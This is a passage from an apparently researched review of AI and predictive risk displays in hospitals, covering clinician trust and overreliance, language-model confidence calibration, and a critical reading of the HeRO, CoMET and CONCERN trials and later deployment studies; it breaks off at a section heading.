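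The advice corrected 139 wrong decisions and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 57. If the dermatologists had always followed the system, it would have corrected 1,384 decisions and made 569 wrong, a net gain of 815. They resisted bad advice well because they resisted nearly all advice. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed advice too readily, so a display that raised trust might have helped the dermatologists but harmed the radiologists.

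Reported trust doesn't reliably predict behaviour. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians said they trusted two versions of an AI system less than a familiar scoring rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI. A later review, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, points out that the AI advice in that experiment was always correct. Any increase in agreement therefore counted as an increase in accuracy, and the experiment couldn't have detected overreliance.

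Two further studies show how easily a display can seem to help clinicians when it may not. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* had nine physicians review outlines that a model had drawn on spinal scans. With uncertainty information, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They also rated the outlines as better, although showing an outline's uncertainty doesn't improve the outline. The physicians may have been faster because they focused on the doubtful areas, or because they looked less carefully, which would be dangerous. We can't tell which from their trust scores and review times. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists gave a system an average trust score of 5.18 out of 7. Their confidence in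 their diagnoses rose significantly, but their accuracy did not.

### Do clinicians read the numbers correctly?

Some critics object that clinicians misread probabilities, so more numbers will only confuse them. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the output as either right or wrong. Hullman and colleagues write that even researchers often misread a 95% confidence interval. One doctor whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed looked only at the colour of the existing sepsis score.

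A common view is that the format of a risk estimate affects how well clinicians understand it. In a 1998 experiment, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked doctors to work out the chance of disease after a positive test. About one in ten answered correctly when given percentages, and nearly half when given the same information as counts of people. A ward display could use counts too, such as "30 of 100 patients with readings like hers develop sepsis".

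That reply covers only part of the objection. Counts helped the doctors combine how common a disease was with how accurate the test was, but a risk display already includes that calculation. Counts don't explain a range of 5% to 60% either. For that patient, it may be clearer to say which result is missing and how it would change her risk: "No lactate result yet. A normal result would lower her risk to about 5%; a high one would raise it to about 60%." A nurse can act on that without knowing what an interval is. SepsisLab's preview of test results does something similar, but its evaluation didn't check whether clinicians understood the preview.

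### Whether a language model's confidence means anything

A language-model agent can state its confidence as a percentage, but displaying that figure can mislead clinicians if it is wrong. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of openly available models on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and larger models were no better. If a model states 90% confidence on cases where it is right 70% of the time, a doctor who believes the figure and defers to the model will also be right 70% of the time, even if she would have been right on 80% of the cases by herself.

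If a hospital checks past answers and finds that the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, it could display 70% instead. But if the model states 90% for nearly every answer, the display would show 70% for nearly every patient. That score would be calibrated, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. A useful confidence score must also discriminate, giving higher values to right answers than to wrong ones.

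Training can improve both calibration and discrimination. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models (4 and 7 billion parameters) to state their confidence more accurately when answering single questions about medical images. Calibration error fell by at least 60% and discrimination improved by at least 26%, with no loss of accuracy. These figures may not apply to larger models or to an agent that follows a patient for hours.

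Confidence scores can mislead when a patient is unusual. An expert told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) about a model that gave a fluent recommendation for a patient unlike any in its training data, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models often fail to recognise when there is too little information for a diagnosis, and describes ConfiDx, a model trained to recognise such cases. Without that ability, an agent that hands patients to a doctor only when its own confidence is low would keep handling the unusual ones itself.

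## Randomised hospital trials of displayed risk

Three large randomised trials, known as HeRO, CoMET and CONCERN, have tested whether showing staff a patient's rising risk helps the patient, which simulated cases can't establish. In each trial, staff saw a regularly updated risk estimate for some patients but not others, and they didn't have to act on it.

| Trial | Patients | What staff saw | What the researchers randomised | Comparison group |
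|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeRO (2011) | About 3,000 premature infants | A changing estimate of sepsis risk | Individual infants | Standard monitoring, no score |
| CoMET (2026) | 10,422 visits to a heart unit | A marker of risk, updated every 15 minutes | Small groups of rooms | Standard monitoring, no score |
| CONCERN (2025) | 60,893 hospital stays | A green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly | Whole hospital units | Usual care, no score |

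HeRO and CONCERN reported fewer deaths with the display, but CoMET found no benefit. All three results have weaknesses that make them hard to accept as reported.

### HeRO: heart rate patterns in premature infants

The infants in the HeRO trial weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. Sepsis is common in infants this small and hard to recognise because the early signs are vague, and some die because they get antibiotics too late. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) describes an earlier sign that the trial's researchers had found. Early in sepsis, an infant's heart rate often varies less than usual, apart from brief slowdowns. Many of these slowdowns are too small to set off the alarm for a slow heart rate, and a nurse glancing at the monitor won't notice the pattern.

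The standard deviation, the usual measure of variability, can miss the pattern too. A flat heart rate lowers it, but a few deep slowdowns raise it, so a sick infant can have a normal value. The software adds a measure of whether slowdowns outweigh accelerations and another that detects a flat line with occasional spikes. A regression model combines the three measures into a probability of sepsis in the next 24 hours.

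Clinicians in the display group saw this risk change over time. Moorman, who led the trial, stresses that they got no alarms or thresholds and did not have to respond.

The main outcome was the number of days an infant was alive and off a ventilator in the 120 days after randomisation. The 2011 trial report gives an average of 95.9 days with the display and 93.9 without it (p = 0.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit on this outcome. Its best-known result concerns deaths, a secondary outcome. According to *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival*, 8.1% of infants died with the display and 10.2% without it, a hazard ratio of 0.78. (A hazard ratio below 1 means that deaths occurred at a lower rate with the display.) If that difference is real, staff would need to use the display for about 48 infants to prevent one death.

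The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.61 to 0.99. With about 1,500 infants in each group, the percentages correspond to roughly 153 deaths without the display and 122 with it. A few more deaths in the display group would have extended the interval past 1. Testing several secondary outcomes also makes a chance finding more likely. If a useless device is tested on five independent outcomes, the probability that at least one reaches the usual standard of significance is 23%.

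It is still reasonable to take the result on deaths seriously, because death matters more than time on a ventilator and both results point the same way. The main outcome may also have measured the benefit poorly, since an infant who survives sepsis but then spends weeks on a ventilator adds few ventilator-free days.

#### Later analyses and criticism

In later analyses of the trial, 11.8% of infants who developed an infection died when staff could see their scores, compared with 19.6% when staff could not. This fits the idea that earlier treatment saved infants with sepsis. Among infants with a bacterial infection, survival without neurodevelopmental impairment was also more common when staff could see the scores. Moorman also cites a shorter length of stay.

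But these analyses included only infants whose infections were found, and the display may have affected which infants those were. Suppose 100 infants have recognised infections and 20 die. If the display leads doctors to take more blood cultures and find 20 more infants with mild infections that would have cleared up unnoticed, the death rate falls from 20% to 17% although no lives were saved. Moorman reports no significant increase in blood cultures or antibiotics, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. The comparison of deaths among all randomised infants avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the larger effect among infected infants.

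Displaying the score did not change the total number of cultures, although one would expect it to increase testing, because sepsis is rare in any given hour and most high scores are false alarms. Moorman suggests that low scores prevented about as many investigations as high scores prompted, and says that clinicians in the study thought so too. If so, staff were using the whole range of scores, not only the high ones. The trial can't confirm this, because the total could also have stayed the same if doctors mostly ignored the score when deciding whether to test.

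A review of a small subset of scores from one centre reached a negative conclusion about the monitor. Moorman finds the randomised result more persuasive and argues that nobody can dispute it without repeating the trial. This argument puts too much weight on a secondary result whose confidence interval ends at 0.99. Later experience in individual units is also hard to interpret. Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening*, studied a Dutch unit that adopted heart rate monitoring and blood tests for inflammation together, so either could explain a change in outcomes there.

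### CoMET: patients who changed beds

The Virginia researchers then applied the same approach to adults. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) is their protocol for a trial on an 85-bed floor for heart patients and people recovering from heart and chest surgery. The CoMET software combines continuous heart and breathing data with laboratory results and nurses' readings. It estimates how many times higher than usual a patient's risk is and plots the result as a comet on two axes of risk, with a tail showing its recent path. Of the three displays, this is the closest to a true trend display.

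Staff could see the comets on screens in the hall and at the central station. Nurses were to check the score whenever they took vital signs, and it also went into the electronic record every hour. Research coordinators joined ward rounds, brought up the display and discussed the trends, so staff had more encouragement to use CoMET than a wall screen alone would give them.

Clinicians did not have to respond to CoMET, but its guidelines suggested that if a patient's score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the nurse should assess the patient and consider telling the nurse practitioner or resident doctor. The researchers chose this threshold, which applied to the change in risk rather than its level, with alert fatigue in mind. From past data, they expected rises of this size two or three times a day on each ward, or about once every three shifts for an individual nurse.

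*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk display in 56 hospital rooms. The researchers divided the rooms into 14 groups and, every two months for 20 months, randomly assigned each group to have the display on or off. They found that the display did not change the main outcome, the number of hours free of clinical deterioration in the 21 days after admission.

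#### An outcome that penalises early transfer

A patient who goes home without an event scores the full 504 event-free hours, one who dies scores 0, and one who needs an emergency transfer to intensive care in hour 26 scores 25. Delaying an event therefore raises the score, as preventing one does, which is usually an advantage. But a patient who is bleeding slowly may need intensive care whatever the ward does. If a rising comet leads the nurse to call at hour 80 instead of hour 100, the patient loses 20 event-free hours, even though the earlier transfer may have saved her life.

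The protocol partly allowed for this. Its secondary aims included comparing patients' outcomes after an emergency transfer and measuring how quickly staff ordered blood cultures, fluids or a rapid response team. These measures could better detect a benefit from earlier action, but the main result comes from a measure that counts early transfer as a bad outcome.

#### How bed moves can hide a benefit

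In CoMET, the display was tied to the bed rather than the patient, and anyone in the hall could see which beds had one. The network meta-analysis in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* rates the trial at high risk of bias because clinicians preferentially moved patients who seemed sicker into beds with the display. When a patient changed beds, the researchers stopped following them for the main outcome and recorded no event. This practice, called censoring, does not bias the result if the patients who leave are similar to those who stay, but the patients who left beds without a display were more likely to be about to deteriorate.

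Suppose the display prevents 10 of the 50 deteriorations that would otherwise occur among 1,000 patients, and staff also move 15 patients from ordinary beds to display beds shortly before they deteriorate.

| | Display beds | Ordinary beds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 50 |
| Moved and censored beforehand | 0 | 15 |
| Deteriorations in the analysis | 40 | 35 |

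The display appears harmful, even though it prevented a fifth of deteriorations. The distortion grows if staff move healthier patients out of the display beds to make room, because the display group then loses patients who would have done well.

An expected 11% of patients would be lost from the main analysis under the protocol, because they changed rooms or because their room switched groups while they were in it. Most of these losses would be harmless, but a few could affect the result. If 5% of patients deteriorated, about 260 of them would be in the group without a display. Moving 50 of those patients to display beds would remove about a fifth of that group's events.

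The bias could have hidden a benefit from CoMET, but the results would look the same if there had been no benefit. It would have been safer to analyse every patient in the group of their first bed. Moves between beds would then dilute a real difference without reversing it, as long as staff hadn't chosen the first bed according to how ill the patient was. The HeRO trial avoided the problem by randomising infants, who stayed in their group wherever their cots were moved.

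The moves also suggest that staff trust the display, since those who move a sick patient into a display bed presumably think it is worth having. They may be right, but the main result does not support this.

### CONCERN: nurses' charting as a warning

CONCERN also looks in nurses' charting for signs of worry other than extra checks. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is normally near 90. Each hour, the software examines the past 24 hours of the record for such patterns and predicts whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24.

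The result appears as a coloured icon on the patient list, the first screen that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. Green means low risk, and red means that the patient is showing signs of deterioration. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), describes yellow as arguably the most important colour because it marks patients whose risk has risen before they show such signs. The designers aimed for 2% to 3% of patients to be red and 20% to 25% to be yellow. On a 24-bed ward, that is five or six yellow patients and usually one red patient or none.

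The CONCERN icon showed everyone the patient's current level in one of three colours, which amounts to a score with two thresholds. Staff had to double-click the icon to see the reasons for the score, a comparison with other patients and a trendline of up to 72 hours. The trial compared units with the whole package to units without it, so its results can't separate the effect of the trendline from that of the icon.

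In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units in four American hospitals, half to the display and half to usual care. The trial lasted a year at each of two hospital systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. All the hospitals kept their existing rules on when to escalate. The trial tested the display together with the training, pocket cards and posters provided to nurses and doctors on the display units.

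| Outcome | Display | Usual care | Adjusted result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays analysed | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 | 128 | Hazard ratio 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | Hazard ratio 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned intensive care transfers | 505 | 377 | Hazard ratio 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Readmissions within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | Odds ratio 0.99 (0.93 to 1.05) |

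The main outcomes were deaths and length of stay. The reduction in deaths is very large for an icon that nobody had to act on. A death was recorded in 0.55% of stays with the display and 0.95% without it, a difference of about one death per 250 stays.

The original ratio for length of stay was 0.91, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced that the system had shortened the average stay by more than half a day. The journal later corrected the ratio, which the network meta-analysis gives as 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99). Given the usual-care average of 7.2 days, that means a stay about seven hours shorter. The announcement also presents detection "nearly two days earlier" as a finding of the trial, but that figure, 42 hours, comes from the team's earlier comparison with an older warning score.

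#### What counted as a death

Rossetti and colleagues followed each stay only until its first event. In the display group, the 30,754 patients discharged alive without an event, plus the deaths, cardiac arrests, sepsis cases and unplanned transfers, add up to exactly 33,024, the total number of stays. The usual-care figures also add up to that group's total. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later would therefore count as a transfer, not a death.

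Counting only first events could exaggerate the benefit, because the display group had more transfers and the table leaves out deaths that followed a transfer. At the usual-care rates, the group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers as first events. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than that. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. A comparison of all deaths, whatever happened beforehand, would be more convincing.

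The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of these events. Doctors often write such orders during a hospital stay. If a red icon led them to discuss dying with a patient's family sooner, the trial would have excluded more of the patients who were going to die from the display group's figures. The display could then have lowered recorded deaths without saving anyone, though there is no evidence that this happened.

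#### Differences between units

The trial had more than 60,000 stays but only 74 randomised units, so chance could leave the groups unequal. The display group had nine intensive care units, compared with twelve in the usual-care group. Usual-care patients had slightly more long-term illness, with an average of 3.51 on a standard index compared with 3.11. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the hazard ratio for death changed little, from 0.636 to 0.644. The ratio for sepsis rose more, from 0.82 to 0.93, so some of that apparent benefit came from differences between the patients.

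Patients on the same unit share nurses, doctors and habits, so their outcomes are not fully independent, and a correct interval should usually be wider than one that ignores this. Rossetti and colleagues write that all their analyses accounted for it. Yet a simple calculation that treats every patient as independent gives almost the same uncertainty for the hazard ratio for death:

standard error ≈ √(1/181 + 1/265) = 0.096

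The published interval corresponds to 0.097. The intervals for sepsis and intensive care transfers match the simple calculation just as closely. Either units hardly differed in ways that affected these outcomes, or the intervals are too narrow. Widening them by a modest 35% would put the interval for deaths at 0.50 to 0.83, and the interval for sepsis would then include 1. The interval for deaths would have to more than double in width before chance became a plausible explanation for the result for deaths.

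Another reason the sepsis result is the weakest is that the 2021 protocol lists cardiac arrest, unplanned transfer and readmission as secondary outcomes, but not sepsis. The definition of sepsis also depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, and a display can directly influence both decisions.

Patients moving between units is a problem here too. Rossetti and colleagues had planned to analyse whole units, but so many patients moved that they analysed individual stays instead. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient spent five days on a display unit and died a day after moving to a usual-care unit, the death would count under usual care. If sick patients moved more often from display units to usual-care units than the other way, the display would look better than it was. Adjusting for time in intensive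 care should remove some of this bias. Staff in CoMET reportedly moved patients to get the display, but no one has reported that in this trial.

#### Feedback from the display to the score

CONCERN's score depends on what nurses do, so displaying it may change its inputs. A nurse who sees a yellow icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks can raise the next score and help turn the icon red. The researchers foresaw that charting habits might change and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim analysis at the first site, they concluded that it needed no update and used the same version throughout.

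That analysis examined whether the model still predicted well. It also matters to a doctor whether a rising score reflects new worry or the nurse's response to the previous score. A trendline doesn't show which, and that is a good reason for the detailed screen to also list the charting behind the score.

### What pooling the trials adds

A network meta-analysis combines trials of several treatments, including treatments that no trial has compared directly. The September 2026 review covers 28 randomised trials of ways to detect deterioration outside intensive care. It sorts the technology into scores with fixed rules, models fitted to data, and continuous monitoring of vital signs. The table gives each odds ratio compared with standard care and the range in which the true value probably lies.

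| Technology | Deaths | Unplanned or emergency intensive care transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Fitted models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

Every range includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. The reviewers rated their confidence in all these comparisons as very low. They found a lower odds ratio for continuous monitoring, but the direct trials of it had mortality data for only 927 patients. This is 11% of the number the reviewers calculated they needed to detect a reduction of one fifth.

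No trial in the review compared the technologies with each other, so the review can only compare them through standard care, by dividing one odds ratio by another. For deaths, the odds ratio for fitted models against fixed rules is 1.22 / 0.91 = 1.34. Its range is wide, 0.41 to 4.11, because it includes the uncertainty of both estimates. The calculation also assumes that the trials had similar patients and standard care, and there is no direct comparison to check it against.

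The pooled result is weaker evidence against displays than it may seem. The main estimates leave out HeRO, because the review excludes trials set entirely in intensive care. They also leave out CONCERN, which mixed ordinary wards with intensive care units. CoMET is included, and its 10,422 visits could make up as much as three quarters of the 13,716 observations for deaths. The estimate for fitted models therefore depends heavily on a trial that the reviewers rate at high risk of bias. CONCERN's hazard ratio of 0.64 falls inside the range for fitted models, so it doesn't contradict the pooled estimate, although hazard ratios and odds ratios are not quite the same.

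The review also puts a pop-up alert and a silent trendline in the same category if both come from a fitted model. A hospital therefore could not use these estimates to choose between the two displays, even if the estimates were far more precise.

### Why the results might differ

The infants in HeRO had a high risk of death, and the score was aimed at one illness with an effective early treatment. In the usual-care groups, one in ten infants in HeRO died, while fewer than one in a hundred patients in CONCERN had a recorded death. Giving useful warning is harder on a heart ward. Moorman notes that heart attacks, dangerous heart rhythms and clots in the lung often occur without any earlier change in the monitoring data. When that happens, a display has no trend to show. Such events are probably a larger share of deteriorations on a heart ward than in a newborn unit.

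Another possibility is that displays help when they show staff something they didn't know. The heart rate pattern HeRO detects is invisible to the naked eye. In CONCERN, the nurse already knew she was worried, but the doctor may not have. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that colleagues rarely look at the concerns nurses write in the record, and that electronic charts have no equivalent of a coloured sheet of paper at the front of the folder. Wan and colleagues add that nurses find it hard to justify their concern when vital signs haven't changed or a model hasn't reached its threshold. A yellow icon on the doctor's own screen could give a nurse some support when she raises her concern.

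CoMET doesn't fit this explanation well, because its score also used patterns in the heartbeat that staff can't see. Staff may have gained less from the score because heart patients in both groups already had continuous monitoring when a doctor ordered it. It is also possible that the information was new and useful but the bed moves hid its benefit.

A missing response plan, the usual explanation when a warning system fails, doesn't explain the pattern here, because CoMET had the most specific guidance of the three and HeRO had none. Stronger response plans may still help. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that called the rapid response team automatically. The hospital had more calls and fewer deaths, but the study was not randomised and shows only an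 association. The system was also faster because ward staff no longer decided whether to call.

Chance remains a plausible explanation for the HeRO result, whose confidence interval only just excludes 1. It is unlikely to explain the difference in deaths in CONCERN, where a bigger worry is bias from how patients moved, how they left the analysis or how their deaths were counted. The results suggest that displaying risk without requiring action may save lives in some settings, but nobody has yet repeated either favourable result.

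We can't tell from any of the trials whether clinicians' judgement improved. Staff in the CONCERN trial may have made more intensive care transfers because they recognised the right patients sooner, or only because they became more willing to transfer patients in general, like the people who saw Kolesnikov's coloured bar. Either explanation could account for a lower death rate, and that may be enough for patients. The difference still matters because a hospital with a fixed number of intensive care beds can't keep lowering its threshold for transfer.

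### Trend against threshold: the missing comparison

None of the three trials compared a trend display with a threshold alert from the same model. HeRO compared a score with standard monitoring alone, CoMET compared a display with no display, and CONCERN compared an icon and its supporting screens with usual care. In each trial, the display group differed from the other group in two ways, because staff had a new prediction and saw it in a particular format. If the CONCERN model had instead sent a pop-up whenever a patient turned red, it might have saved as many lives, more, or fewer.

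New trials will not necessarily fill the gap. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial in several South Korean hospitals, in which every group starts with usual care and switches to the new system at a randomly chosen time. This design fairly tests whether a system is better than usual care, but it doesn't compare one display format with another.

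A direct test would use one model and randomise how staff see its risk estimates. Some units would get an alert when the risk crossed a fixed value, and others would see the risk as a line on the patient list with no alert. A third group, with the model running silently, would show whether either format was better than none. The researchers would also have to count bedside checks, in case one format did better only because it prompted more of them.

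A trial comparing threshold alerts with a trend display would have to be large, because the difference between two displays is probably smaller than the difference between a display and no display. If 2.0% of patients die with threshold alerts and 1.6% with the trend display, researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more because patients on the same unit tend to be similar.

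Researchers could learn something sooner from outcomes closer to the clinician's decision. The network meta-analysis recommends measuring the time until someone assesses the patient at the bedside, the reasons staff don't respond, and how often a warning changes the diagnosis or treatment.

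## Displays in everyday use: deployment studies and interviews with clinicians

Hospitals often install warning displays without a randomised trial. Studies of these installations record things that trials tend to leave out, such as whether anyone looked at the display and what staff thought of it. Most lack a comparable group of patients treated at the same time without the display, so they provide better evidence of how staff use it than of whether it helps patients.

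### A surgical ward with no alarms

*Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms* (Leenen, Rasing and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing trends alone. The study took place on a 24-bed surgical ward at Isala, a large Dutch teaching hospital, and followed 56 patients who wore a chest patch after bowel, liver or pancreas operations. The patch measured heart rate and breathing rate every minute, and nurses could see both as trends on a mobile device or a computer. Nurses assessed the trends every four hours, instead of waiting for an alarm, and recorded what they found. Doctors discussed the trends on the morning round.

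Nurses recorded an assessment in 536 of 666 shift reports (80.5%). That is a high rate for a task that no alarm prompted, but the nurses had unusual support. A researcher coached staff at the start of day and evening shifts from Monday to Friday, and the team sent feedback on their performance every two weeks.

According to the paper's abstract, staff recognised all 17 deviating trends in time. This evidence is limited because the results count these trends as cases that staff detected, so a trend that everyone missed might not be included. The methods also set no time limit for "in time". The number of trends is uncertain too, as the text on clinical outcomes gives 13 but lists follow-ups that add up to 14: five heart tracings (three of which led to a change in medication), one diagnosis of pneumonia, one patient whom nurses watched more closely, and seven trends that fitted a complication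 or diagnosis staff already knew about.

Recognising a trend did not always help the patient. An 81-year-old man's heart rate jumped on the morning after a colon operation. A tracing showed a fast but otherwise normal rhythm, and staff took no further action. The fast rhythm returned several times the next day, and on the third morning his breathing failed. He went to intensive care with sepsis from a lung infection and later died. The abnormal trend had been visible for two days, but nobody can tell from one case whether earlier treatment would have saved him.

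The study's software produced 212 high warning scores in about 4,900 hours of monitoring. If each had set off an alarm, nurses on a ward with 24 monitored patients would have heard about one an hour. A fixed threshold might also have missed one of the more useful discoveries. A nurse described a patient whose heart rate became abnormal after every dose of metoclopramide, an anti-sickness drug, and doctors stopped the drug once the pattern was clear.

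The hospital then tried the approach on more patients, still without alarms. *Impact of wearable wireless continuous vital sign monitoring in abdominal surgical patients* (Leenen, Ardesch and colleagues, 2024) compared 194 monitored patients with 714 who had similar operations before the change. The median stay fell from 5.5 days to 5.0. Evening and night calls to the junior doctor about abnormal vital signs fell from 15.3 to 7.7 per 100 patients.

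Both results are hard to interpret. The shorter stay appeared only among bowel patients, and a smaller share of the monitored ones had rectal surgery (17.4%, compared with 27.8%), which tends to need a longer recovery. The main statistical adjustment separated bowel surgery from liver and pancreas surgery, but not rectal surgery from colon surgery, so the mix of operations may explain some of the difference. Nurses may have made fewer calls because they dealt with problems earlier, or because a stable-looking trend reassured them. Severe complications were equally common in both groups (9.8%), which is mildly encouraging, but only 19 monitored patients had one, too few to rule out some harm from calls that nurses didn't make.

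A randomised trial of a similar device might have helped. Ward nurses in the trial got an automatic alert when a patient's vital signs moved away from baseline. But *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports that COVID-19 restrictions ended the trial at 57% of planned enrolment, and that all 230 monitored patients came from one hospital.

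### Cardiac arrests before and after a CoMET display

The University of Virginia, which ran the CoMET trial on its heart wards, also put the comet display in its 24-bed pediatric intensive care unit. Large screens show each child's risk of circulatory and breathing trouble in the next 12 hours, and the comet's tail shows how that risk changed over the previous three hours. In *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (2025), Spaeder, Lee and colleagues counted cardiac arrests in the unit for 18 months before and 18 months after it adopted the display.

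There were 26 arrests before and 25 after, but the second period had more patient-days, so the rate fell from 3.0 to 2.4 per 1,000 patient-days. At the old rate, the unit would have had about 31 arrests in the second period. The difference of about six was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

A more striking secondary result was that arrests in which staff could not restart the child's circulation fell from 1.4 to 0.4 per 1,000 patient-days (about 12 arrests before and 4 after). Spaeder and colleagues suggest that staff who had seen the risk rising were better prepared, particularly when they had to insert a breathing tube, which can itself trigger an arrest. But the share of children who died in the unit after an arrest did not change, so it is unclear whether the display helped more of them survive.

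In any before-and-after study, other changes over the same years can produce the result, and Spaeder and colleagues did not adjust for the children's ages or illnesses, or for the type of arrest. The display also came with a rule that a doctor or advanced practitioner had to assess any child whose score had risen by 2 in three hours or was above 4. Keim-Malpass and colleagues had suggested the same rise for adults. Scores above 4 occurred about 21 times a day, and the researchers could not measure how often staff followed the rule. If children did benefit, the reason could be the trend, the rule or the training that came with them. The display's manufacturer gave the university free access to the software.

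### Silent icons in Minnesota

*Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* (2025) describes a pilot by University of Minnesota researchers in a 30-bed unit for patients who need closer attention than an ordinary ward can give. The system used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into the record software of hundreds of hospitals. When a patient's score was high enough, a coloured icon appeared on the patient list. The researchers chose this passive alert to spare staff from pop-ups. The hospital expected the charge nurse, who coordinates the unit during a shift, to examine the patient and call for help if necessary.

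The researchers compared the 111 days before the icons were introduced with the 111 days after, measuring the time from an alert to the first staff action. In both periods, staff had typically acted before the score reached the alert level, by 469 minutes without the icons and 359 minutes with them. With the icons in use, the first response therefore typically came about six hours before an icon appeared. Deaths, intensive care transfers and length of stay did not change significantly, but with about 150 patients in each period, the pilot could have detected only a very large effect.

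The alerts were late partly because the score can only use data already entered in the record. Patient Safety Solutions discusses another hospital, where nurses said they usually entered readings half an hour to two and a half hours after taking them. Some inputs, such as an unscheduled blood test, may also exist only because a clinician is already worried. However, the measure of timing may exaggerate how late the alerts were. Patients on such a unit get a lot of treatment, so some action will often come before an alert even if nobody has yet realised that the patient is deteriorating.

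Charge nurses acknowledged 18.6% of the alerts. This probably understates use, because a nurse could have seen an icon and gone to the bedside without recording it. But the recorded acknowledgements don't look like prompt responses. In earlier figures from the same pilot, the median time between an alert and any documentation was 11.7 hours (Willis, Beacom and colleagues, *Enhancing in-Hospital Patient Safety With the Epic Deterioration Index*).

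The icon was tied to a threshold, so the pilot is stronger evidence against silent threshold alerts than against trend displays. It does show that staff may still ignore an alert even when it doesn't interrupt them.

### A threshold that started a conversation

Stanford Hospital used the same score very differently. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied four general medical units where a score of 65 out of 100 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor. The alert carried instructions for them to hold a short joint review, or huddle, and work through a checklist of possible causes. They had to consider preventive steps but did not have to give any particular treatment.

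The score was not especially accurate. In the hospital's own tests, about 20% of patients above the threshold deteriorated, and the threshold caught only about 20% of deteriorations. A conference handout from the Society of Teachers of Family Medicine describes what appears to be the same workflow. Its sample alert gives the patient's risk of intensive care or a rapid response call over the next 6 to 18 hours as "1 in 5", which is less misleading than "high risk" alone.

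#### How regression discontinuity works

Gallo and colleagues had no randomised comparison group, so they compared patients whose scores peaked just below the alert threshold with patients whose scores peaked just above it. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 gets no alert and one whose score peaks at 65.1 does, yet the two are about equally ill. Near the threshold, it is close to chance who gets the alert, because a pulse taken just after a walk to the bathroom could push a patient's score over it.

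The researchers plotted the share of patients whose care was escalated against the patients' highest scores. They fitted one line to patients who scored just below 65 and another to those who scored just above, then measured the gap between the lines at 65. Without an alert, there should be no gap. If, in an invented example, the line for patients below the threshold reaches 40% at 65 and the line for those above it starts at 30%, the alert and everything that followed it reduced escalations by 10 percentage points.

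| Outcome | Change at a score of 65 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation (rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Intensive care transfer | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The main estimate comes from the 963 of 9,938 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65. Its interval comes close to zero, and it contains zero if the researchers also include patients more than 9 points away. In the study's favour, they found no significant gap at 65 among patients whose scores the software calculated but didn't show to anyone.

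#### Why the score does not get the credit

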